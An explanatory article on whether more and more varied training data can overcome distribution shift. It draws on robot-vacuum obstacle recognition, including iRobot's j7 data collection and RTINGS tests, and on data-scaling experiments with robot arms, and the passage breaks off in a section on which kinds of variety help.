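# Can more training data eliminate distribution shift? Dataset diversity, robot perception and the long tail of unexpected situations

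## What distribution shift is and what more data could do about it

Many robot vacuums carry a camera and a perception model, usually a neural network, that labels what lies ahead in each image, such as a cable, shoe, sock or bare floor. Engineers train the model on a large collection of floor photographs that people have labeled. If the robot then meets a half-deflated foil balloon with a ribbon, and none of the photographs showed one, the model has no label for it but still outputs an answer. If that answer is "bare floor", the robot drives over the ribbon, which winds around its brush.

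Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem *distribution shift*, meaning that the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from. The obvious remedy is to collect the missing data, such as photographs of balloons. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery illustrated the limits of this remedy with a story about Roomba vacuums. The vacuums kept driving through dog waste and smearing it around the house, so the company collected a large and varied set of dog-waste images. A customer replied online that he wished it had also collected images of rugs, because his robot mistook black stripes for cliffs and cleaned one small square of his rug over and over. An exchange on social media is thin evidence, but there is real reason to worry that customers' homes will contain surprises the company didn't think to collect data for.

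### Three ways for the data to differ

Let x be an input, here a camera image, and y its correct label. The *training distribution* is the probabilistic process that produced the examples a model learned from. The *deployment distribution* is the process that produces the inputs it receives in use, which here means customers' homes, with their lamps, pets and habits. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, written P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this as the standard definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after finding the same idea under names as different as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points".

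An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if inputs like it have zero or almost zero probability under the training distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of the term, and that people tend to blame "OOD data" for any failure.

The probability of an image x and its label y together can be written as P(x) times P(y|x) or as P(y) times P(x|y), where the bar means "given". Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort distribution shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

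In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a robot trained on daytime photos may have to work at night under a single lamp, or dust may smear its lens. A sock then looks different in the image, but the correct label is still "sock". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list blurred cameras, bad weather and lopsided sampling among the usual causes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

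In *label shift*, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the appearance of each class, P(x|y), does not. Suppose a dark, curled shape turns up twice as often in images of socks as in images of pet waste. If the training homes had nine socks for every mess, Bayes' rule gives odds of 18 to 1 in favour of a sock. In a home with an untrained puppy and three messes for every sock, the same image favours pet waste by 3 to 2. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey notes that the correction is easy when the engineer knows the new frequencies, because the engineer can keep P(x|y) and replace only P(y). A vacuum maker seldom knows those frequencies for a particular home.

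In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, so P(y|x) changes. If the maker fits a new brush that snags on rug fringes, an image of a fringe that was correctly labelled "floor" now needs the label "obstacle". Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three types of shift. More photographs with the old labels would make the problem worse by reinforcing an answer that is now wrong.

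The foil balloon doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, treats a new class of object as a change in the inputs, while Hodge and colleagues classify it as label shift, but the choice matters little. Hodge and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between the domain in which a system is supposed to work and the part of that domain its model has learned. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain of a traffic-sign reader for European cars, so the reader isn't expected to handle it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may fail on it because only a few training images showed one. The balloon is like the rare European sign because a vacuum is supposed to work on a living-room floor.

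### Where the mistakes come from

Sort everything the robot encounters into kinds of situation. Write $p_k$ for the share of encounters that belong to kind k in deployment, and $e_k$ for the model's error rate on that kind. The overall error in deployment is then

$$E = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) writes the sum for two groups, assuming that each group looks the same in training and deployment and only the groups' shares change. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes scoring robots the same way, weighting their success on each held-out condition by how often people's requests involve that condition.

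Some invented numbers make the sum concrete. Suppose a vacuum encounters 10,000 objects.

| Kind of object | Encounters | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (shoes, socks, cables) | 9,500 | 0.2% | 19 |
| Uncommon (a dog lead, a spilled plant) | 450 | 4% | 18 |
| Never photographed | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The robot is right more than 99% of the time, but never-photographed objects, which make up half a percent of its encounters, cause 52% of its 77 mistakes. Their share of the harm can be even larger, because some mistakes do more damage than others. If an average mistake on a never-photographed object does five times the damage of any other mistake (a jammed brush compared with a nudged shoe), these objects cause 84% of the total harm.

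An engineer could easily miss this, because the usual test measures the error on photographs set aside at random before training. Such a test contains nothing of the third kind, so the expected result is 37 mistakes in 9,950, an error rate of 0.37%, which is less than half the true figure. Beery warns against splitting data at random in this way, which in her experience often produces false confidence.

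The table also helps show what data to collect next. If more photographs of shoes and socks reduced the error on common objects to zero, that would prevent 19 mistakes. Photographing half of the missing kinds would also prevent 19 if the model then did as well on them as on the uncommon ones, because 25 encounters would produce one mistake instead of 20. Eliminating every error on common objects is surely harder, though finding out which kinds are missing is not easy either.

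Averages hide failures in measured results too. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data with four groups, two of which together supplied 90% of the training examples. They then tested a model for tabular data with all four groups in equal shares, so only the groups' proportions had changed. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

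The third row of the table covers many different situations, which researchers call the *long tail*. Each is rare, but together they make up a noticeable share of what a robot encounters. Examples include a balloon, a dental retainer, a pet tortoise and the skirt of a Christmas tree. None of them would justify its own photography campaign, but a fleet of robot vacuums in enough homes will encounter all four. Roads have a long tail too. Beery mentions a self-driving car confused by a truck carrying stop signs. The rarity of these situations limits how much of the tail any data collection can cover.

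### Ten thousand photographs of one kitchen

"More data" can mean two different things. A company could take 10,000 photographs of one kitchen, or 10 photographs in each of 1,000 kitchens. Both datasets are the same size, but the second has greater *dataset diversity*, the number of different conditions (homes, objects, lighting, cameras) that a dataset contains.

A little statistics brings out how much this matters. Suppose the engineers want to estimate something simple, such as the average brightness of kitchen floors. Brightness varies between kitchens, with variance B, and between photographs of the same kitchen, with variance W. With K kitchens and n photographs in each, the variance of the estimate is

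$$\frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}$$

The second term is W/10,000 under both plans. The first term is B for the single kitchen and B/1,000 for the thousand. Taking more photographs of the single kitchen does not reduce the first term. A network learns far more than average brightness, but it has the same difficulty because it cannot learn from one kitchen which features are common to kitchens in general and which are specific to that kitchen, such as its linoleum.

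Diversity also has to match the use. For a robot that will only ever work in that one kitchen, the 10,000 photographs are the better dataset. The important measure is *coverage*, the share of deployment situations for which the training data contain similar examples. A dataset can be very diverse in ways that don't increase coverage, as when it shows a thousand kitchens, all photographed at noon.

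Robot researchers now largely agree that diversity in training data matters more than volume. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the most consistent finding on robot data, but it also calls for experiments that vary the two independently, since many existing comparisons do not. *EgoVerse* (2026), a project that records first-person video of people at work for robots to learn from, includes an experiment that comes close. The researchers trained on 1 to 16 scenes with different amounts of data. Past a moderate amount, extra data from the same scenes brought diminishing returns, while extra scenes kept helping. However, they measured this with a proxy score, not with a robot doing the task. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that variety in environments and objects is crucial, but that some other kinds of variety matter less or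 may even interfere with training.

### Two readings of "eliminate"

Could enough data of the right sort eliminate distribution shift? The word has two readings here, and they lead to different answers.

Taken literally, eliminating distribution shift requires the training and deployment distributions to be identical, which Beery says is "never true in the real world". No dataset has ever represented all of reality, and one that did would go out of date as the world changed. Sinha and colleagues observe that even when the distributions match perfectly, a model can still do badly on rare inputs because it learned from a finite sample in which those inputs hardly appeared.

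Engineers don't always want the training data to match deployment. Storkey describes a common practice of discarding examples of frequent classes so that rare ones are equally represented, and he calls it a deliberate form of shift. The Roomba case is similar. A company that collects many images of dog waste deliberately makes that class far more common in training than it is on real floors. The model may then mistake dark socks for waste more often, but most owners would accept that in exchange for a clean carpet.

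The other reading requires only that the remaining difference be harmless. The shares in the sum can change in any way, as long as the error rate is low on every kind that occurs. If all the error rates were equal, changing the shares would not change the total.

Theory gives this reading some support. Storkey argues that covariate shift makes no difference to a model that has learned the true P(y|x). His example is a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk that goes with a given habit, so a correct model stays correct. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned the idea into a theorem. Suppose that P(y|x) is the same in training and deployment, and that the family of models under consideration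 contains the true relation. Then ordinary training, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess error in deployment shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where n is the number of training examples, and $I_S$ and $I_T$ measure how much information an average training input and an average deployment input carry about the model's parameters.

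Quantity and diversity enter this expression separately. In the simplest case, linear regression on features that vary independently around zero, the numerator is the sum, over all features, of each feature's variance in deployment divided by its variance in training. Suppose the two features are the size of an object and the brightness of the room. If both vary as much in training as in deployment, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If the photographers always worked in similar light, and brightness varied in training with only a hundredth of its deployment variance, the sum is 1 + 100 = 101. The company would then need about fifty times as many photographs for the same accuracy, or it could vary the light by having the photographers also work in the evening. If brightness never varied in training, the ratio would have no finite value and the guarantee would not hold for any n.

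The theorem's scope is debatable. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to nearly contain the true relation, but they also prove that ordinary training is no longer optimal when the model family does not contain it. The main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. It assumes there is no concept shift, so it does not apply when concept shift occurs. The theorem is more useful for judging which data help than for predicting how any particular vacuum will perform.

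Engineers need the harmless-difference reading, which also leaves room for remedies other than data. Sinha and colleagues urge roboticists to judge the competence of the whole robot, not just its perception model. A vacuum that detects the balloon as an obstacle and steers around it has avoided a failure, even if it cannot recognise the balloon.

The answer to the title question depends on what "eliminate" means. More data cannot make the training and deployment distributions identical and keep them that way. Whether it can make the difference harmless is an empirical question. The answer depends on how far the share of encounters with kinds of things missing from the dataset can shrink as the dataset grows, and on how much the error rate on those kinds falls when a model has learned features from other data that carry over to them.

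## How a robot vacuum learns to recognise obstacles

More photographs of rugs might not have helped the customer who asked for them after their Roomba mistook black stripes for cliffs. Most robot vacuums detect stairs with infrared sensors that point at the floor and measure how much light comes back. Dark surfaces absorb infrared, so the robot stops as if it had reached an edge. More images can't correct this because the decision doesn't involve an image model. Training data can only improve the parts of a robot that learn from data, which in a robot vacuum are mainly the software that interprets camera images.

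### From bumper to camera

The oldest obstacle sensor is the bumper, a movable front section that trips a switch when the robot pushes against something heavy. In *Obstacle Avoidance*, a guide to the robot-vacuum tests at the review site RTINGS, Lanctot doubts that this counts as avoidance, since the robot has already hit the object. A sock is too light to trip the switch, so the robot drives onto it.

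Simple infrared sensors detect large objects at close range. Better ones measure distance by timing a pulse of light. If the pulse returns after two nanoseconds, it has travelled about 60 cm, so the object is 30 cm away. Lidar measures distance this way in many directions, using a laser. The laser is often in a spinning turret on top of the robot, so its beam is several centimetres above the floor and passes over socks and cables. RTINGS's *Roborock Saros 10R Robot Vacuum Review* (2025) describes a newer design with three fixed lidar sensors in the body instead of a turret. In structured light systems, a projector lights the area just ahead of the robot, usually in infrared, and a sensor measures the reflections in enough detail to work out an object's profile.

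All of these sensors measure geometry, so they need few or no training examples. A laser pulse returns from a pet tortoise much as it does from a shoe, even if no training image shows a tortoise. When the sensors fail, the cause is usually physical. A floor-length mirror reflects the laser, so the robot maps a room that doesn't exist. The shiny, sloping sides of a steel pet bowl are also hard to detect.

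A camera adds colour and texture, but it needs light. *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review*, a support page from Roomba maker iRobot, warns that the headlight on the company's robots is too weak for them to run in the dark. To recognise objects, a robot also needs a model trained on labelled images. The Roomba 980, an earlier robot, used its camera to build a map and locate itself on it, but MIT Technology Review reported that it could not recognise objects.

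### Why detection is not enough

When a dark shape appears in the camera image, the detector, a network that locates likely objects, draws a box around it. A classifier then turns the pixels inside the box into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score for each class it was trained on. The class with the highest score becomes the label. One network often does both jobs. Because the object rests on the floor, software can use the camera's height and tilt to convert the box's position in the image into a position on the robot's map. iRobot's robots then put a temporary "Keep Out Zone" around that position.

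Detecting an object isn't enough to decide how large the zone should be, because, as Lanctot explains, a robot can't treat every object alike. It should give pet waste plenty of room, since even a brief touch means an unpleasant cleanup. If it kept that far from every shoe, it would miss large areas of floor.

The size of the loss is easy to estimate. If a robot stays a distance m away from an object whose outline is convex and has perimeter P, the strip of floor it leaves dirty has area

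$$A = Pm + \pi m^2$$

A shoe that covers a rectangle of 30 by 10 cm has a perimeter P of 80 cm. A margin of 2 cm around it leaves about 170 square centimetres dirty, and a margin of 15 cm leaves about 1,900. With ten shoes scattered around a hall, the wide margin would leave 1.9 square metres of floor dirty, and the narrow one less than a tenth of that.

The classifier's label is never certain, so the robot also has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that running into pet waste is 200 times as bad for the owner as leaving one dirty strip, and that a robot passing at the narrow margin would touch the waste. The wide margin is then better whenever the probability of waste exceeds 1 in 200. An object labelled as a sock therefore gets the wide margin if it has a 1% chance of being waste. A better classifier could rule out waste more often, which would let the robot clean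 closer to socks.

Two robots that RTINGS compared show this trade-off. According to its *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021), the camera-based j7+ leaves a wide gap around obstacles and some floor uncleaned. The lidar-based eufy E20 gets much closer and cleans more effectively, but it occasionally hits things or gets stuck.

### What iRobot collected for the j7

The Roomba j7 went on sale in September 2021. SlashGear reported that iRobot based its object recognition on about a million images. Employees supplied many of iRobot's images. Pantazis and Salvaris (2022), in *Matching Multiple Perspectives for Efficient Representation Learning*, used data from hundreds of employees' homes. Other images came from outside testers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes people who ran test robots several times a week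 for several weeks in return for gift cards worth $30 to $120. iRobot found some of them through Betabound, a site where gadget enthusiasts volunteer to try new products.

Hundreds of homes are much more diverse than one kitchen, but coverage depends on whose homes they are. People who work for a robot company or test gadgets for fun may well live differently from the average customer. The collection process also changed what the camera recorded. iRobot told MIT Technology Review that its agreement encouraged collectors to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from the rooms where the robot worked. That was sensible for privacy, but a room without children is probably tidier than many that customers' robots will have to clean.

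Pet waste needed a different approach, because a robot cleaning ordinary homes rarely comes across it. iRobot's staff made imitations from Play-Doh. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* quotes Colin Angle, the chief executive at the time, on how many they made: "Many, many thousands." SlashGear reported hundreds. The engineers could vary the shape, floor and lighting as much as they were willing to. But Play-Doh may differ from real waste in sheen or texture, so the network could learn to recognise the models rather than the waste itself.

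At launch the j7 recognised only cables, charging docks and pet waste. The image collection already included shoes and socks, but iRobot held back recognition of them for a software update later in the year. iRobot evidently needed more than images of a class before relying on the model to recognise it.

The company was more confident about pet waste. iRobot (2021) promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste. The offer lasted a year from purchase, applied in a limited number of jurisdictions and covered only the robot, not damage such as a ruined carpet. iRobot did not explain why it limited the offer to solid waste, but runny waste has little height and no typical shape, which makes it harder to detect and to imitate in clay.

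Images from customers' own robots would match deployment best, but most stay out of the training set for privacy reasons. iRobot says it cannot view an owner's obstacle photos unless the owner contributes them, and that it deletes the rest after 30 days. Testers' images were less protected. Workers in Venezuela who labelled them for iRobot's contractor Scale AI shared at least 15 in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot ended the contract after MIT Technology Review asked about the leak. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers wanted help with strange shapes in homes very unlike those they knew. The labellers therefore faced a distribution shift too, and a wrong guess would have become a wrong label in the training set.

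### A hundred times as many labels

Pantazis and Salvaris did one of the few published studies of how data of this kind affects accuracy, while Pantazis was an intern at iRobot. The robots took about ten pictures a second as they cleaned as usual. An existing detector then cut out boxes around likely objects, which gave 261,695 boxes for training. For the test, people labelled another 27,626 boxes by hand. The 12 classes were all things a vacuum should avoid, such as cables, socks, shoes, clothes and pet waste.

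The training set contains far fewer objects than boxes. Pantazis and Salvaris note that a robot may see the same object 3 to 20 times in one cleaning run. At that rate, the 261,695 boxes represent about 13,000 to 87,000 encounters with objects. The number of distinct objects is smaller still, because a robot can encounter the same shoes in the same hall on later runs.

Training had two stages. In the first, a small network learned features from all the training boxes without labels. One of the methods for this, SimSiam, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, then adjusts the network until the features of one copy predict those of the other. In the second stage, the researchers froze the network and trained only a *linear layer* on top, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. They trained this layer with 1%, 10% and 100%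 of the labels.

Their own method, *polygon matching*, improves the first stage. The robot's mapping system records the robot's position and the camera's direction, so software can project every box onto a plan of the floor. Two boxes that overlap on the plan probably show the same object from different sides. The network then learns to give these two views similar features, whereas plain SimSiam would use two altered copies of one view.

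The results below are percentages of test boxes classified correctly. In the last two columns, every class counts equally, however many boxes it has. The first row uses features from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The networks in the other rows also started from ImageNet but then learned from the home images.

| Source of the features | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, all labels | Class average, 1% of labels | Class average, all labels |
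|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 57.8 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Home images, SimSiam | 74.0 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Home images, SimSiam with polygon matching | 75.5 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 58.2 |

With plain SimSiam, a hundredfold increase in labels raised accuracy by only 3.8 points, which removed about a seventh of the errors. Learning features from unlabelled home images made a much bigger difference. A classifier with those features and 1% of the labels easily beat one with ImageNet features and all the labels.

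The best class average is only 58.2%, twenty points below the same model's overall accuracy, so the model must do much worse on rare classes than on common ones. As a hypothetical example, both figures would result if three common classes supplied 80% of the boxes and the model got 86% of those right, but only 49% of the boxes in the other nine classes. Polygon matching raised the class average more than the overall accuracy (by 1.7 points against 0.7 with all the labels). Pantazis and Salvaris suggest that rare classes benefit most when the network uses every available view of them.

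The experiment varied the number of labels but kept the homes fixed, so the small gain from labels does not prove that more data hardly helps. Even in the 1% condition, the network had learned its features from every training box in every home. The linear layer also has few weights to learn. The network, ResNet-18, produces 512 features, so with 12 classes the layer has about 6,000 weights, and a few thousand labels can train it fairly well. The extra labels might have been more useful if the researchers had retrained the whole network.

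The training boxes are also a problem because they came from a detector trained on earlier data with 12 labelled classes, so any object it missed never entered the training set. The detector also appears to have supplied the training labels. If so, training on a larger share of the labels also meant training on more of its mistakes. Pantazis and Salvaris do not state whether the test boxes came from homes absent from training, and all of those boxes belonged to the 12 known classes. The study therefore gives no estimate of what the model would do with a foil balloon.

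### Longer lists

Since 2021 the lists of recognised objects have grown. iRobot's later press release for the Combo j7+, a version that also mops, lists eight kinds of hazard. The company's support page now lists ten for the j7 and most of its newer camera models: cords, pet waste, socks, shoes, clothes and other fabrics, backpacks, pet toys, pet bowls, litter boxes, and cats and dogs. It lists only cords and pet waste for the j6. The Saros 20, the 2026 flagship from competitor Roborock, can identify more than 200 objects, according to Tom's Guide's *I tested the Roborock Saros 20 and it's a must-have*.

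These counts are hard to compare, since "pet toys" alone could cover hundreds of things. They also don't measure how often the robot identifies each object correctly, which was the weak point in Pantazis and Salvaris's results. The dental retainer and the pet tortoise are still not on iRobot's list, although the company says its robots will probably avoid other obstacles too.

### The same objects in the same places

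Independent tests give a better idea of what robots do in practice. For the RTINGS obstacle test, a tester lays carpet over half the room and puts out two pairs of shoes, two socks, a USB cord, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and two small piles of fake pet waste. The objects and their positions are the same for every robot. The tester records whether the robot avoids each object and whether it needs help. Any contact with the fake waste counts as needing help. Each robot gets three runs, and Lanctot writes that the worst run determines the score.

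The j7+ scored 9.2 out of 10 on this course in 2025, when RTINGS added the obstacle test to its review and the robot was already four years old. It avoided 93% of the obstacles on bare floor and 58% on carpet, never needed help and always avoided the pet waste. The Saros 20, with its list of more than 200 objects, did worse. RTINGS's *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) calls its obstacle avoidance "disappointing". It avoided most obstacles on bare floor but did much worse on carpet, and owners cannot rely on it to avoid pet waste. It also treated large pieces of debris as obstacles and did not clean under dining chairs.

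The Saros 20's result probably comes from its software rather than its sensors. RTINGS found that its predecessor, the Saros 10R, consistently avoids pet waste, and attributes the difference to software because the two robots share the same hardware. Software also includes things other than training data, such as the rules for how much room to leave around an obstacle, so Roborock's data didn't necessarily get worse. Still, a newer robot with a long list of recognised objects can be worse at avoiding pet waste, the obstacle owners care about most.

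Other reviewers disagree about the Saros 20. Expert Reviews' *Roborock Saros 20 review* lists "outstanding object avoidance" among its strengths. Both verdicts may fairly describe what the reviewers saw, because tests like these involve few encounters. The j7+ percentages exactly match 14 successes out of 15 on bare floor and 7 out of 12 on carpet, which would fit three runs with five objects and three with four. If so, "always avoided pet waste" means the robot avoided it in all six encounters. A robot that hits pet waste in a third of its encounters would still have almost a 9% chance of avoiding it six times in a row.

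More runs on the same course would reduce that uncertainty but, like more photographs of one kitchen, would reveal little about other homes. A robot could do well on the course because its model works well on that particular carpet. The j7's result is also harder to interpret because iRobot's training and RTINGS's test both used fake waste.

A fixed course can't measure how a robot responds to unforeseen objects, because its objects are known in advance. RTINGS chose typical problem objects and published the list, and every one of them is also on iRobot's list. In the invented table of 10,000 encounters, the test covers the first row and leaves out the third, where more than half of the mistakes occurred. A longer course of common objects has the same limitation. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* ranks robots on a course with 24 common household obstacles, though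 it adds a more chaotic "torture test". To test responses to unforeseen objects, testers would need objects that the makers had no chance to prepare for, and they would have to replace them once the makers had seen them. That would make it much harder to compare a new robot with one tested years earlier, as a fixed course allows.

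## What robots gain from training in more homes with more objects

Pantazis and Salvaris gave their classifier a hundred times as many labels but kept the same homes. Other researchers have varied the number of homes and objects, but with robot arms rather than vacuums. An arm reaching for a bottle in an unfamiliar kitchen shares a problem with a vacuum approaching a sock there, because both depend on a network that has never processed images of that room. The arm experiments provide the strongest evidence that more varied data can reduce the harm from distribution shift.

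### The same bottle in 32 places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough of these experiments. The team used imitation learning, in which a network, called a *policy*, learns to copy human demonstrations. People performed each task with a hand-held gripper that carried a camera, and the policy learned to predict the gripper's movements from the images. The team collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials with a real arm.

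In the pouring task, the arm grasps a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. The cap stayed on during tests. In the other main task, the arm picks up a computer mouse and places it on its pad. A tester gave each step up to three points, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect run scores 1.

To separate the effect of rooms from the effect of objects, the team built three kinds of training dataset. One contained the same bottle and mug in up to 32 places, another contained up to 32 sets of bottles and mugs in one place, and the last paired each of 32 places with its own set. They did the same with mice and mouse pads. They then tested each policy in 40 trials, in places or with objects that were absent from its training data.

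| Places, objects or pairs in training | Pouring, new places | Pouring, new objects | Pouring, both new | Mouse, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The columns come from separate batches of tests, so only scores within a column are strictly comparable. In every column, a policy that was nearly useless after training on one example became fairly good after training on 32.

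Part of that gain could come from the number of demonstrations, which grew with the number of places. But the team also trained policies on fractions of the data, so the two effects can be separated. Training on about 430 pouring demonstrations from four places produced a score of 0.50 in new places, while about the same number from 32 places produced 0.80. Extra demonstrations with the same objects and places soon stopped helping. With 64 sets of objects in 16 places, 800 demonstrations gave a score of 0.78 and 6,400 gave 0.73.

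Once a robot had trained in all 16 places, bringing more objects to each one no longer improved its pouring score. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a large video dataset and reviews the evidence on diversity, reports the scores in new places with new objects. With one set of objects per place, the score rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with 16. With four sets in each of the 16 places, it was 0.73. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each.

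They tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places with new objects. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPocket*, later found a similar trend for the mouse task using a different gripper, 64 pairs of places and objects, and 1,600 demonstrations.

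### How fast the error falls

Lin and colleagues found that the error, meaning the shortfall from a perfect score, roughly follows a *power law* in the number N of training places, objects or pairs:

$$E(N) = \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

Here β is the error at N = 1, and α determines how fast the error falls. Multiplying N by a factor k divides the error by $k^{\alpha}$, whatever N was before. To halve the error, N must therefore grow by a factor of

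$$k = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

The amount of data needed to halve the error depends heavily on the exponent α. For example, it takes 4 times the data if α is 0.5, about 10 times if α is 0.3, and about 1,000 times if α is 0.1. With an α of 0.1, cutting the error to a quarter would take about a million times the data.

Exponents from robot experiments cover an even wider range. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on 1 to 16 kinds of object, with a separate detector that draws a box around the target. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm insert pegs into holes of different sizes. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, mentioned in the first section, trained a policy on up to a million demonstrations before adapting it to four household tasks. The table's exponents for Lin and colleagues come from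 straight-line fits to the logarithms of their raw scores.

| Experiment | What N counts | α | Growth in N that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, pouring in new places | places | 0.84 | 2.3 times |
| Lin and colleagues, mouse in new places | places | 0.47 | 4.4 times |
| Lin and colleagues, mouse, both new | pairs | 0.68 | 2.8 times |
| Wu and colleagues, discarding rubbish | kinds of object | 0.76 | 2.5 times |
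| Xu and colleagues, peg with 10 mm to spare | demonstrations | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 4 mm to spare | demonstrations | 0.19 | 38 times |
| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | demonstrations | 0.08 | 5,800 times |

The exponents for places and objects are encouraging, because at those rates a company that had photographed 100 homes could halve its error by photographing a few hundred more. Error falls more slowly in the lower rows, but N counts demonstrations there, and a new demonstration may repeat a place or object already in the data.

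The two peg results differ only in how exact the movement had to be. Xu and colleagues found that the amount of data needed rises very steeply as the clearance approaches a limit, and that adding a camera to the arm's wrist improved that limit. Similarly, a robot vacuum could be trained to pass a cable at 2 cm or to stay 15 cm away. If the peg results apply to vacuums, the narrow margin would take far more data to learn reliably, and a better sensor might be an easier way to achieve it than collecting that data.

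The very low exponent in the last row is based on only four points. For one of them, the policy had no prior training, and a power law can't accommodate N = 0, so the researchers used the number of demonstrations from the later adaptation. Leaving that point out hardly changes the result. Going from 100,000 to a million demonstrations raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.58, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.10.

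Lin and colleagues extrapolate from a power law to predict that the mouse task would reach a score of 0.99 with 1,191 pairs of places and objects. They have not tested this, and their largest training set had 32 pairs. The prediction assumes that the error keeps falling towards zero, but the error might level off at a floor that more data cannot lower. The team considered adding a floor to the formula but decided that six data points were too few to estimate one.

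Wu and colleagues compared several curves and found that two, an exponential and a curve with a built-in floor, fitted their results better than a power law. They conclude that performance saturates, whereas a power law would let it grow without bound. But performance is also bounded under a power law in the error, because the score can only approach 1. The difference between their two best curves matters more. Under an exponential without a floor, the error would eventually fall faster than under any power law, while a floor would keep it from ever reaching zero. Both curves fitted almost equally well, and measurements at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 objects aren't enough to tell which would hold at a thousand.

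### A hundred homes

The robotics company Physical Intelligence ran a similar experiment with household chores. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The researchers trained versions of it on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct training samples for each version, so only the variety of locations changed. They then had the robot put dishes in a sink, pack things into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data.

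Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. The researchers also trained a version on data from the test homes, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well. If the two really performed equally, the shift to unfamiliar homes no longer measurably hurt the robot's performance on these chores in these homes, and its remaining mistakes had other causes. But the paper's comparisons typically use about ten trials per task, so a modest gap could have gone undetected.

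The result also needed a lot of other data. Before learning from the 104 locations, the model trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in a variety of homes. A version trained only on the 104 locations did much worse. Even a version trained on the test homes did significantly worse without the other data. The full model therefore learned from more than 104 homes.

Lin and colleagues' policies also depended on earlier training. They started from DINOv2, an image model already trained on a large collection of photographs. A pouring policy that started from DINOv2 scored 0.90, while the same network trained from scratch scored 0.03. Training data from the 32 places helped the policy pour in new rooms, but it was not enough to teach the policy to interpret images, an ability that came from DINOv2's much larger-scale training.

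*$\pi_{0.5}$* also reports a separate test in which the robot had to pick up a named item from a kitchen counter. Training in more locations also improved performance on this test, partly because each new home brought new household items. Performance improved faster on new examples of familiar categories than on categories absent from training. Data from more homes will therefore probably help a robot vacuum recognise an unfamiliar shoe sooner than it helps with a foil balloon.

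In three real homes, the robot did about as well as in the mock ones. The paper lists problems that remained, such as unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and an arm that blocked the camera's view of the spill the robot was supposed to wipe. Training in more homes would give the robot examples of more handles, but the blocked view has more to do with the robot's build and could happen in any home.

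### Which kinds of variety help

A company collecting more training recordings has to decide what to vary between them. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared varying the scenes with varying the objects. The researchers trained the $\pi_{0.5}$ model further by reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task and learns from its successes and failures. The robot practised only in simulation, where it had to grasp and lift household objects.

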